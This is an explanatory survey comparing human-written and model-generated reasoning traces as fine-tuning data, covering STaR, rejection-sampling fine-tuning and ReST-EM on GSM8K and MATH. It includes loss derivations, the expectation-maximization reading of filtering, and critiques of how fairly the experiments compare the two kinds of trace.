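# Self-generated versus human-written reasoning traces as fine-tuning data for language models

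## Who wrote the reasoning: five kinds of training trace

One way to make a language model better at mathematics or programming is to train it further on worked solutions. The written steps that lead from a question to its final answer are called a *reasoning trace*. Human-written traces were long considered the best for this purpose because people had checked them. In several more recent experiments, however, models often learned more from traces written by a machine, sometimes the model being trained and sometimes a stronger one. This result matters to anyone who pays for training data. It also matters for reward inference, the attempt to estimate what reward someone's behaviour serves, because a worked solution is an example of such behaviour.

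Models learn from human-written traces, but researchers disagree about whose traces work best. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on school math problems with human-written solutions, and it solved 20.6% of new problems. When they trained it to give only the final answer, it solved 5.2%.

### How a model trains on a trace

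The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. SFT takes a question x and a solution made up of the tokens y₁, y₂, … y_T, and it adjusts the parameters of the model (the *target model*) so as to shrink this quantity, the loss:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

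Each term in the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so an unexpected token adds much more to the sum than an expected one. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) write the loss in this form in *Shape of Thought* and average it over all training examples. The same rule applies to a decisive step in the algebra and to the word "therefore". No term measures correctness, so the model is trained on a wrong solution in the same way as on a right one.

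The formula also means that, during training, the tokens before each position always come from the trace. When the model solves a problem alone, it has to continue from its own tokens, and Cobbe and colleagues observe that a solution that goes off course soon becomes unrecoverable.

The same probabilities yield *perplexity*, the standard measure of how expected a text is. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a trace the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. Their product is 1/16, and their geometric mean is the cube root of that, about 0.4. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean, which here is the cube root of 16, or about 2.5. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose between two or three equally likely tokens each time. The SFT loss for this trace, in natural logarithms, is 2.77. Dividing by three and exponentiating gives 2.5 again, so a trace with low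 perplexity is one on which the loss per token is already low before training starts.

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, measured the same kind of human-written solutions to school problems under two open models and got 4.54 for Mistral-7B and 3.27 for Llama 2 13B. They take low perplexity before training as the sign that a model is *familiar* with a text. A text is *off-distribution* if it is improbable under the model's own output distribution. But perplexity is an average per token, so the many easy tokens in a solution that restates the formula and copies the numbers out again can lower it without making the one hard step any easier.

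Models can generate as many solutions as needed, but many are wrong, so most methods *filter* them before training. In mathematics the filter compares the final answer with a reference answer, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. It does not examine the steps, so a trace can pass even though its reasoning is wrong. Such a trace is a *false positive*, and Chandra and colleagues give an example. A student must pick four courses out of six, including English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. Nine programmes qualify: three with both algebra and geometry, three with algebra alone and three with geometry alone. The trace, from Google's open model Gemma-2-27B, reaches 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 by counting the three programmes with both mathematics courses three times.

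### The human solutions in GSM8K and MATH

Most comparisons between human and machine traces take the human traces from two datasets, and neither is an unbiased sample of how people reason.

GSM8K contains about 8,500 school word problems, about 7,500 of them for training. Cobbe and colleagues hired freelancers on Upwork to write the first thousand problems and solutions, then worked with the data-labelling company Surge AI to collect the rest. The problems take two to eight steps, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them. The contractors were told to explain as much as possible, in whatever style came naturally, but their solutions are short. In one problem, a woman bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them. The solution is three lines with one calculation each, giving 8 dozen, 96 cookies, and 6 per person.

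Cobbe and colleagues checked the set by having other workers solve every problem again, then repaired or discarded the problems on which the final answers disagreed. In a further round on a smaller subset, 1.7% of problems still produced disagreement. These checks compared final answers, much like the filter for machine traces, so the claim that human solutions are fully correct rests partly on the same kind of test.

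The GSM8K solutions are also not entirely human-written. Most calculations are followed by a note in double angle brackets that repeats the sum for a calculator program. Hard-coded rules and a fine-tuned language model inserted these notes, and training treats them as ordinary tokens. The GSM8K solution in Ren and colleagues' appendix still contains them. Some of the perplexity of "human" text in GSM8K may therefore come from these notes.

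MATH is harder. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) assembled 12,500 problems, 7,500 of them for training, from American competitions for the country's strongest school-age mathematicians, such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME. They credit the problems to the Mathematical Association of America and the curation to the competition mathematics community. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who dislikes mathematics got 8 right in an hour and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. Every problem comes with one step-by-step solution, with the final answer boxed so that a program can find and check it.

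The solutions suit readers who train for such contests. One problem asks how many different pairs of marbles someone can draw from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones. The two-sentence solution adds the one pair of yellow marbles to the "4 choose 2", or 6, pairs of different colours, for a total of 7. That is enough for a practised reader, but anyone else has to work out why the four is the number of colours and not of marbles.

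These datasets include only one solution per problem, but people can write more. Many of the MATH problems are on the Art of Problem Solving website, where participants post their own solutions. The dataset behind *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (2024) takes 14,223 solutions to 6,469 competition problems from that site, an average of more than two per problem.

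### One problem, two solutions

Ren and colleagues use an algebra problem from MATH as their opening illustration. The task is to find the distance between the points (0, 15) and (8, 0). The human solution puts the coordinates into the distance formula without stating the general formula, then goes from the square root of 64 + 225 to the answer, 17, in one step. After the word "or", it gives a second solution. The two points and the origin form a right triangle with legs of 8 and 15, which belong to a well-known Pythagorean triple, so the hypotenuse must be 17.

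OpenAI's GPT-4 uses one method and writes out every step. It cites the Pythagorean theorem as the basis for the distance, gives the general formula, and names the two points before substituting their coordinates. It then squares the differences, adds the squares to get 289, and takes the square root, with each step on a separate line.

Both texts are correct. The human one assumes a reader who knows the formula, can see at once that 64 plus 225 is the square of 17, and perhaps remembers the triple. Because SFT trains on every token, the human text also makes the target model practise giving an answer and then starting over with a different method. Mistral-7B solved more new algebra problems after training on GPT-4's answers than after training on the human ones (30.2% against 20.6%), but the example by itself cannot explain why, because the two solutions differ in author, wording, amount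 of detail and number of methods. It also provides no evidence about what a model learns from its own writing, since GPT-4 rather than Mistral wrote the model-generated solution.

### Five sources of traces

Researchers have tried to pull these differences apart by varying where the traces come from. Five sources recur.

*Human-written* traces are solutions composed by people, such as those in GSM8K and MATH.

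*Paraphrased human* traces keep a person's solution but put it into the words of a different model. Ren and colleagues told GPT-4 to restate each solution without changing its problem-solving logic, and Chandra and colleagues told Gemma-2-27B to preserve correctness and add no new details. One example from Chandra and colleagues asks for the chance that a random point in a square with sides of length 4 falls within one unit of the centre. The human solution and the paraphrase both divide the area of the circle by the area of the square and get π/16; the paraphrase just opens by inviting the reader to imagine a circle. Comparing a human solution with its paraphrase isolates wording in principle, but paraphrases tend to add some detail too. GPT-4's rewritten algebra solutions average 267 tokens, compared with 163 for the originals.

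*Teacher-generated* traces come from a different, usually stronger, model that works from the question and decides how to solve it. GPT-4's direct answer may therefore differ in every step from its paraphrase of an existing solution. Because teacher-generated traces aren't based on a checked original, they may also be wrong. Chandra and colleagues sorted their teacher's traces by final answer, whereas Ren and colleagues warned GPT-4 that some of its direct answers might be wrong when they asked it to reword them.

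*Self-generated, filtered* traces come from the target model, or from an earlier version of it, and have passed a filter. Ren and colleagues gave Mistral-7B five attempts at each question, kept one correct attempt at random, and dropped the question if all five failed. These traces differ from teacher-generated ones in who wrote them, and therefore in which questions they cover. Chandra and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per MATH problem and kept at most one correct solution for each. This left 5,809 correct traces from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma and 1,295 from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, which was one of the target models, compared with 7,500 human solutions. A small model's own traces therefore make a small training set that leans towards questions the model could already answer.

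*Self-generated traces with a hint* are meant to get round this limit. Researchers give the target model the answer, part of a solution or a whole solution while it writes, then remove that help from the prompt before training. Ren and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the complete human solution and asked it to rewrite the solution in its own style. The prompt illustrated that style with two correct answers Mistral had earlier written without help, each paired with the human solution to the same question. This is close to paraphrase, except that the model that rewrites the solution is also the one that will train on it. Even with this help, only 73.7% of the GSM8K rewritings and 24% of the algebra ones passed the filter. Hendrycks and colleagues also use the term "hints", but they left the partial solution in the prompt during both training and testing, so their experiment measures how well a model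 can use help, not what it learns to do without it.

The table compares the five kinds of trace. The lengths are averages from Ren and colleagues' experiments, in which GPT-4 was the other model and Mistral-7B was the target model.

| Source | Author of the steps | Author of the words | Check on correctness | Tokens, GSM8K / MATH algebra | Solutions per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | a person | a person | varies; fresh solving by other workers in GSM8K | 129 / 163 | one in these datasets |
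| Paraphrased human | a person | another model | that of the original, if the paraphrase is faithful | 157 / 267 | usually one per original |
| Teacher-generated | another model | another model | a filter, or none | 180 / 329 | any number |
| Self-generated, filtered | target model | target model | a filter | 199 / 380 (before filtering) | any number that pass, often none for hard questions |
| Self-generated with a hint | target model, with help | target model | usually a filter | – | any number that pass |

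In both datasets, the human solutions are the shortest and Mistral's own attempts the longest, so swapping one for the other changes the length of the training text as well as its author. If researchers keep several machine solutions per question, the number of examples also grows. If they filter out questions the model cannot solve, the two training sets no longer cover the same problems. When a model learns less from correct human solutions than from machine-written ones, the cause could therefore be the author, the wording, the detail, the number of examples or the filter.

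## STaR and rejection-sampling fine-tuning: keeping the solutions that reach the right answer

STaR (2022) and rejection-sampling fine-tuning (2023) are early methods for training a model on its own solutions. Both keep a generated reasoning trace if it reaches the right answer. STaR was designed to produce traces for questions that came with answers only, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning to produce more traces for questions that already had a human solution. Neither was designed to test whether training on a model's own solutions works better than training on human ones. Their results made self-generated traces look promising, but the baselines they beat need careful examination.

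### The STaR loop

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), began with a practical difficulty. A model that sees a few worked examples in its prompt will imitate them and reason step by step, which is called few-shot prompting. But such a model usually did much worse than one fine-tuned on a large set of plain answers, and fine-tuning on reasoning required thousands of written traces that nobody wanted to pay for. STaR needs only about ten written traces, plus a large set of questions with known answers:

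1. The model receives the ten worked examples followed by a new question, and writes a trace and an answer.
2. A filter keeps the trace if the answer is correct.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt. The filter keeps this second trace if it ends in the marked answer. Zelikman and colleagues call this step *rationalization*.
4. The original pretrained model trains on all the kept traces. The prompts used in training no longer contain the hint.
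5. The newly trained model writes the next round of traces, and the loop continues until accuracy stops improving.

Each round trains the original model afresh, instead of training the latest version further, in order to limit overfitting.

Without rationalization, questions that the model always gets wrong never enter the training set, so the loop stalls once the model can't solve any new ones. Giving the model the correct answer as a hint adds some of these questions, but the resulting traces vary in quality. When asked how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog, with "bark" marked as correct, the model gave a reason: dogs bark to communicate with each other. When asked what would easily hide a snake, with "thick forest" marked, it restated the question and named the thick forest without giving a reason. Both traces pass the filter, and once the hint is removed, both look as if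 the model found the answer by itself.

### The filter as a reward

The filter has a precise interpretation in reinforcement learning, where a model adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Suppose that for question xᵢ, with correct answer yᵢ, the model produces a trace r̂ and an answer ŷ. It earns a reward of 1 if ŷ equals yᵢ and 0 otherwise. Written with an indicator function 1(·), the expected reward over all questions is

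J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷ = yᵢ) ]

where the expectation E runs over the traces and answers that the model might produce. This expectation is a sum of probabilities times rewards, and only the probabilities depend on the model's parameters. Since the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, the gradient of J is also an expectation:

∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(r̂, ŷ | xᵢ) ]

The factor on the right is the direction in which SFT moves the parameters when it trains on that trace. The indicator multiplies it by one if the answer is right and by zero if it is wrong. Sampling traces, discarding those with wrong answers and taking one SFT step on the rest therefore estimates this *policy gradient*.

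Suppose a model can write three traces for a question: A with probability 0.5, which is sound; B with probability 0.3, which ends in a wrong answer; and C with probability 0.2, which is a false positive. Then J is 0.7, and the gradient is 0.5 ∇ log p(A) + 0.2 ∇ log p(C). Training raises the probability of C along with that of A because the indicator depends on ŷ, not r̂. B contributes nothing to the gradient and becomes less likely only because the others become more likely.

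STaR only approximates this gradient, as Zelikman and colleagues point out. It takes many training steps on each batch of traces, and it decodes greedily, picking the most probable next token each time instead of sampling. In the example, greedy decoding would normally give A and never C. Greedy decoding makes the estimate less noisy but biases the training set towards traces the model already considers likely. Those traces have a low loss before training starts, so they change the model less than rationalized ones do, at least in the first round. Rationalized traces fit the formula less well, since the model wrote them with the answer in view and might rarely have written them without it.

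### What STaR was compared with

All the experiments used STaR to train GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The main test was CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge with five options each. STaR reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-J fine-tuned to give the answer directly. A fine-tuned GPT-3, about 30 times larger, reached 73.0%. Rationalization accounted for part of STaR's gain, since STaR reached 68.8% without it.

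STaR reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds on adding numbers with up to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a baseline trained on answers alone. That baseline trained on 10,000 problems, whereas STaR drew a new 10,000 from a pool of 50,000 in every round, so STaR also had access to more problems. Rationalization made learning much faster here, raising accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32% after one round. Without it, the model generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next.

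All of these baselines trained on answers without reasoning, so the results show that a model can gain a lot from its own reasoning traces compared with none, but not that it gains more than it would from human-written ones. For addition, some evidence points the other way. Zelikman and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on fully written-out calculations achieved perfect accuracy on sums like those in training. A program could write those calculations because the method of addition is known.

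GSM8K includes human solutions, so STaR could have been compared directly with fine-tuning on them, but here too the fine-tuned baseline learned only the final answers. It solved 5.8% of the test questions, while STaR solved 10.7%, or 10.1% without rationalization. The nearest figure for human solutions is Cobbe and colleagues' 20.6% for a GPT-3 of the same size, nearly double the STaR result. The two models performed about equally when trained on answers alone (5.2% for GPT-3 and 5.8% for the model used in STaR). The comparison is loose because the models and training procedures differed and STaR had usable traces for only 30.3% of the questions, but if anything, it favors the human solutions.

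Self-generated solutions are also not always more detailed than human ones. On GSM8K, GPT-J used the same number of calculation steps as the human solution in 53% to 57% of cases, and when the numbers differed, it typically used fewer. Sometimes it had skipped steps, and once it ignored redundant details and solved a seven-step problem in one step. The extra length of Mistral-7B's solutions in Ren and colleagues' experiments therefore reflects that model and its prompts, and may not hold for self-generated traces in general.

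### Raters preferred the model's explanations

The STaR paper directly compares its traces with human-written ones only once, on how convincing readers find them. Zelikman and colleagues chose 50 CommonsenseQA questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR training. Each question came with an explanation from the model before training, one from the model after training, and one by a crowdworker from an earlier dataset. Twenty raters each ranked the explanations for ten questions. They were 30% more likely to rank the STaR explanation above the one from before training, and 74% more likely to prefer it to the human one.

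The human explanations were a weak baseline. In a newer release of the same dataset, the misspelled sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" appears more than 400 times. Zelikman and colleagues used explanations from the older release where they could, but that sentence still appeared in the test as the human explanation for why fungus grows in caves. The model's explanation only restated that fungus grows in caves, but it was at least on topic. The human text could be better when the crowdworker had made an effort. For a question about where James might look for a potato in his apartment, the crowdworker ruled out the root cellar because apartments seldom have one, while the model only stated that pantries are the most likely place.

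The choice of questions also favoured the model, because it left out every question the model had failed. Zelikman and colleagues do not claim that the model's explanations are human-level, and they take the result as a sign of how hard it is to get good explanations from people. This is a useful warning for any comparison between human and machine traces, because "human-written" can mean a competition mathematician's proof or a sentence that someone pasted in to get paid. A model may well learn more from its own traces than from pasted sentences of that kind.

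Many of the model's explanations were false positives, with faulty reasoning but a correct answer. With five options, a guess is right 20% of the time, and simple word association raises that to about 30%. In one trace, the question is where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run home. The model correctly answered that it was a tree, but its explanation was that squirrels are not small dogs.

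Zelikman and colleagues also tried to enlarge the training set by sampling at a higher *temperature*, which makes less probable tokens come up more often. This let more false positives like trace C in the example above into the training set, and the resulting models were worse. In the arithmetic experiments, the written calculations gradually became meaningless.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

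A year later, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built a successful method around high-temperature sampling in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They wanted more training data for GSM8K without writing new problems, so they had models write new solutions to the existing ones. They reasoned that a good student can solve hundreds of word problems in a day but will struggle to invent varied ones.

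They first fine-tuned a model from Meta's LLaMA family on the human solutions. The fine-tuned model then generated 100 solutions to every training question at a temperature of 0.7. They removed solutions with a wrong final answer and used a Python program to remove those with a wrong calculation. They then extracted the list of equations from each remaining solution and kept one solution for each distinct list. When two solutions had the same equations, they kept the one whose wording differed more from the rest. Finally, they fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the human solutions and the selected generated ones together.

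One of the questions asks how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. One solution divides 12 by 60 to get $0.20 a minute and multiplies by 50. Another divides 50 by 60 to get the fraction of an hour and multiplies by 12. A third does the whole calculation in one line. All three reach $10, and the method keeps them all. It also counts two solutions as different even if one only writes 3 + 4 = 7 as 4 + 3 = 7, or puts the same equations in a different order.

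Several differences from STaR may explain why high-temperature sampling helped here. A GSM8K answer is a number, so a guess almost never passes the filter, and the Python check catches some errors in the steps. The model that generated the samples had also already trained on about 7,400 human solutions, while GPT-J was given ten examples in a prompt. The samples are self-generated, but they imitate those human solutions and include GSM8K's calculator notes.

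The table gives the GSM8K accuracy (in per cent) that Yuan and colleagues report. The pooled samples came from the two 7-billion-parameter and two 13-billion-parameter models.

| Target model | Human solutions only | Human + own samples | Human + pooled samples | Correct own samples per question | Distinct own solutions per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 49.3 | 53.3 | 5.25 |
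| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 52.1 | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 55.4 | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 56.5 | 88.7 | 2.78 |

Every training set in the table contains the human solutions, so the gains come from adding self-generated traces to human ones. The table does not show what would happen if the model's traces replaced the human solutions. ReST-EM, a later method in the same family, allows a comparison closer to replacement.

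In the same experiments, LLaMA-7B reached 30.9% when trained on only half of the GSM8K training set. Adding the other half, about 3,700 human-written problems with their solutions, raised accuracy by 5.0 points, and adding some 40,000 self-generated solutions raised it by another 5.8. By this rough comparison, the human data helped far more per example. But it also added new questions, while the generated solutions covered questions already in the set, which is why Yuan and colleagues expected this difference.

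Not all generated text helped. They also trained a model to generate questions from solutions, then used it to write new questions for solutions that LLaMA-7B had produced. Training on these pairs, alone or mixed with the human-written data, gave worse results than training on the human-written data alone. Some of the solutions contained errors, and some of the questions did not fit their solutions.

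### Does the number of distinct solutions explain the gain?

Yuan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the number of distinct solutions per question. Their best evidence comes from LLaMA-33B, which solved the training questions most reliably, with 88.7 correct samples out of 100, but produced the fewest distinct solutions, apparently because it had memorised the human ones. It was the only model in the table that did not improve when trained on its own samples. Training it on the pooled solutions of the four smaller models raised its accuracy from 54.6% to 56.5%, and adding its own samples to that pool raised it to 57.9%.

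Leaving the duplicates in gave LLaMA-7B about 400,000 training examples instead of 47,000, and its accuracy went from 41.7% to 43.6%. For the three other models tested, accuracy fell by about one or two points. So more than eight times as many examples made little difference when most of them repeated equations already in the set.

These differences are small, however. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so an accuracy near 42% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of questions alone. The trend within LLaMA-7B is also uneven. Going from 1 to 12 samples per question raised accuracy from 37.6% to 41.6%, but going from 12 to 100 added only 0.1 points, even though it more than doubled the number of distinct solutions per question, from 2.20 to 5.25.

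Larger models also fit the explanation poorly. The pooled set has 12.84 distinct solutions per question whichever model is trained on it, yet LLaMA-65B fell from 59.3% to 59.0% with it, and LLaMA2-70B from 63.2% to 62.3%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that better models benefit less from any fine-tuning data because they have already learned more in pretraining. That is plausible, but it could also partly explain why LLaMA-33B did not improve when trained on its own samples.

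LLaMA-7B's 49.3% is the most impressive result but also the hardest to interpret. The other three models in the pool were all better at mathematics, so most of the pooled solutions LLaMA-7B trained on were probably teacher-generated. The jump from 41.7% to 49.3% could come from the greater variety of solutions, from the stronger models that wrote them, or from a training set more than twice as large (104,000 examples against 47,000). A run with 400 samples from LLaMA-7B alone would have helped to separate these causes, but the reported runs stop at 100 samples per model.

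LLaMA-33B gained nothing from its own traces and about two points from those of weaker models, which is some evidence against the idea that a model learns best from its own writing. The number of distinct solutions explains this better than who wrote them. It could also explain some of the advantage of machine traces over human ones, even without any difference in how they are written, because a model can supply more traces per question.

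### The method in 2025 and 2026

Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, but the method is still in use. One reason is that it takes little compute. Sampling all the solutions from LLaMA-7B took about 10 GPU hours, compared with 82,000 for pretraining the model. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a Tencent model for robots and other physical agents, describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning as a separate training stage after reinforcement learning.

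Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, use rejection sampling to train longer reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers a problem, comments on its answer and tries again, and rules select which exchanges to keep. After training on these, the model gets 2 attempts at each of a further set of problems, then 10 at those still unsolved, then 100 at those that remain. The extra attempts at harder problems counteract the filter's tendency to fill the training set with easy ones. As in STaR, the final training run starts from the original model. The first stage alone raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition, which has only 30 problems, from 6.7% to 16.7%. Liu and colleagues compared their results with those from training on a 32-billion-parameter model's traces, which they describe as a soft upper bound. They did not compare them with results from human-written traces.

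*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) examines what self-generated traces can do without any human solutions. Its main hypotheses were fixed before training. The task is to apply a series of filters and operations to a range of integers and give the resulting number. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote 192 solutions to each of 100 problems and was trained on the correct ones. It solved 67.3% of new problems before training and between 65.9% and 69.6% afterward, depending on the choice of training problems. Three rounds, each with samples from the latest version of the model, brought it to 70.1%. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, reached 77.8% on the same problems as the three-round run.

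GRPO may have done better partly because it also uses wrong solutions. It samples several solutions to a problem and compares each reward with the group's average, so a wrong solution receives a negative weight, whereas rejection sampling would give it zero. GRPO also drew new samples at each of its 300 steps. Rejection sampling was further limited by having few correct solutions to hard problems. In the mixed-difficulty training set, the hardest third of problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct solutions. Chaudhry tested one model on one artificial task, and the result doesn't contradict the GSM8K gains, which came from training that started with human solutions and kept them in the training set. But it shows that a model can train on thousands of its own correct solutions and hardly improve.

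The term "rejection-sampling fine-tuning" is now also used for training on another model's solutions. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) defines it as training on the correct solutions of a *teacher* model, and cites Yuan and colleagues for it. In the paper's experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the solutions in the main training sets, and LLaMA3-8B and DeepSeekMath-7B trained on them. Gains reported for rejection-sampling fine-tuning may therefore be evidence about teacher-generated traces.

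## ReST and ReST-EM: the comparison with one solution per question

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning added a model's own traces to the human ones, but ReST-EM, a method developed at Google DeepMind and described in *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), replaced the human ones. The paper also reports a smaller test in which each question had exactly one solution, written either by a person or by the model. Fine-tuning on the self-generated solutions gave better results. Of the early experiments, this one comes closest to comparing the two kinds of trace directly, though it does not control for several other differences between them.

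### ReST in machine translation

ReST-EM adapts an earlier method for translation. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, start with a model trained on human translations and alternate two steps. In the Grow step, the model translates each source sentence many times, and its samples join the human translations in one pool. A reward model trained on human preferences then scores the pool. In the Improve step, the translation model trains only on texts that score above a threshold. Several Improve steps follow each Grow step, with thresholds that rise from 0.7 towards 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the training set gets smaller and better. Using each batch of samples for several training runs saves compute, because sampling is the most compute-intensive part.

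The human translations stay in the pool to keep the model from drifting too far, but they must pass the same threshold as the samples.

On German-to-English translation, the model's average reward was 70.9 out of 100 after training on human translations alone. Adding its own unfiltered samples raised this to 71.9. Four Improve steps raised it to 77.8, and a second Grow step with three more Improve steps raised it to 83.1. Most of the improvement therefore came only once the filter was in use. However, the reward model both selected the training texts and graded the results. Human raters scored every version of ReST above the baseline, but they ranked the versions differently from the reward model. Gulcehre and colleagues conclude from the human scores that a single Grow step is best, even though further ones keep raising the reward.

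### Expectation-maximization

Singh and colleagues applied the method to mathematics and programming, where a solution is either right or wrong, so rising thresholds have no purpose. They also removed the human texts from the pool, because such data may be hard to get or "may not always be optimal for learning". Like STaR, ReST-EM restarts training from the original base model in every round.

The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a general statistical procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the observation is a success, and the hidden part is the solution that led to it. Let O be a variable that equals 1 for a success, and let the filter give a reward r(x, y) of 1 if solution y to question x is correct and 0 otherwise. The probability of success given a particular solution, p(O = 1 | x, y), is then just r(x, y), and the model's overall chance of solving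 the question is

p(O = 1 | x) = Σ_y p(y | x) · r(x, y)

Training should raise the logarithm of this quantity. The sum runs over every text the model could write, so nobody can compute it. The procedure gets around this with a second distribution over solutions, q(y | x), which turns the sum into an average:

log p(O = 1 | x) = log E_q[ r(x, y) · p(y | x) / q(y | x) ]

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). Moving the logarithm inside the average therefore gives a lower bound:

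log p(O = 1 | x) ≥ E_q[ log r(x, y) ] − KL( q ‖ p )

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the model's own distribution p and is zero when the two are the same. The algorithm raises the bound by alternating between two steps.

In the *E-step*, the model stays fixed and q changes. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, q must give wrong solutions no probability at all. That makes the first term zero, and the best q is then the one closest to the model's own distribution:

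q(y | x) = p(y | x) · r(x, y) / p(O = 1 | x)

This is the model's distribution with the wrong solutions removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up to sum to one. Sampling solutions from the model and throwing away the wrong ones produces draws from exactly this distribution.

The *M-step* holds q fixed and updates the model. Only the divergence depends on the model, and minimizing it means maximizing E_q[ log p(y | x) ], which is SFT on the solutions that passed the filter.

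In the STaR example, the model wrote the sound trace A with probability 0.5, the wrong trace B with 0.3 and the false positive C with 0.2. In one round, the E-step removes B and gives A a probability of 5/7 and C a probability of 2/7. A perfect M-step would make the model match these probabilities, so its success rate on this question would rise from 70% to 100%. But C would also rise from 20% to 29%. A second round would change nothing, because the ratio of A to C would stay at 5 to 2.

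On a single question, the procedure can only make the model more likely to write correct solutions it could already write. Further progress has to come from the parameters that all questions share. Training on correct solutions to one question may help the model with another question it has never solved, and the next round can then collect a solution to that one.

The objective that Singh and colleagues optimise differs slightly from the derivation. It leaves out the division by p(O = 1 | x), so a question that the model nearly always solves supplies many more examples than one it rarely solves. With 32 samples per question, the imbalance could be as high as 32 to 1, but ReST-EM limits it to 10 to 1 by keeping at most 10 solutions per question. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) describes a stricter rule of keeping one random correct sample per question, so that questions the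 model is already good at don't fill the training set. Every question that the model has solved then counts equally, as in the derivation.

### What the PaLM 2 models gained

Singh and colleagues tested ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models. For mathematics, the small PaLM 2-S and the large PaLM 2-L each generated 32 solutions to every problem in the MATH training set of 7,500. For programming, PaLM 2-L and a second small model, PaLM 2-S*, generated 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory problems from APPS, a collection of coding tasks with test cases. The prompts contained a few worked examples.

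Singh and colleagues report that test accuracy on MATH improved by 5.94 points for the small model and 6.34 for the large one, and on APPS by 5.6 and 6.4 points. Yuan and colleagues had found that larger models gained less from self-generated solutions, and Singh and colleagues present their results as the opposite trend. But they compare only two models on each benchmark, and the gains differ by less than a point. The results do show that a large model can still gain about as much as a small one when the problems are hard enough.

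Most of the gain in test accuracy came in the first round. Training accuracy rose steadily with each round, but test accuracy on MATH rose only a little after the first, and on APPS it fell in the second. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the APPS training set is less than a third the size of the MATH one.

Another experiment tested whether the model needed several rounds or just more samples. The base PaLM 2-L generated three times as many solutions and was trained on them in a single round. The resulting model solved 40.3% of the MATH test problems, compared with 41% after two normal rounds and 41.9% after three. That fits the idea that later rounds help because a better model writes the samples, but the differences are small. Even on all 5,000 MATH test problems, an accuracy near 41% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Chaudhry, who also compared repeated rounds with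 a single one, had predicted before sampling that repeating would gain a few points, "maybe not past seed noise".

To test whether training on its own solutions made PaLM 2-L better at mathematics or only made its output more uniform, one can give the model K attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once. The trained model beat the base model for every K, though usually by the most at K = 1. When the most common answer among 64 attempts was used, the trained model got 48.8% right and the base model 44.0%. So the training made PaLM 2-L more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve, as the derivation suggests it should, and the trained model kept an advantage when both models had many attempts.

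ReST-EM also beat training on the human solutions, with a larger gain for the large model. But ReST-EM had up to ten solutions per question and several rounds of training, while the human data had one solution per question. Singh and colleagues themselves call the comparison "not entirely fair".

### One solution each

To make the comparison between human and self-generated solutions fairer, "Beyond Human Data: Scaling Self-Training for Problem-Solving with Language Models" uses only the MATH questions with at least one correct self-generated solution, about 5,000 of the 7,500. One fine-tuning run used the human solution to each of these questions, and the other used one self-generated solution, picked at random from the correct ones. The run on self-generated solutions gave the better model. Using several solutions per question and three rounds of ReST-EM on the same questions improved the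 result further.

Both training sets had the same questions and the same number of solutions, so the variety of solutions that Yuan and colleagues credited for their gains can't explain this result. Greater accuracy is unlikely to explain it either, because some of the self-generated solutions were probably false positives.

Length is a more serious problem. If PaLM 2 was as wordy as Mistral-7B was in Ren and colleagues' experiments, the self-generated set contained about twice as much text for the same number of solutions, with more of the intermediate steps written out. The model might have learned just as much from human solutions with the same amount of detail.

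The solutions in the two sets may also use different methods for the same problems. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) pairs a human and a model solution to each of 4,895 hard competition problems and finds that people and models choose systematically different strategies, even when both get the right answer. The matched test changes strategy, wording and level of detail at once, so it can't separate their effects.

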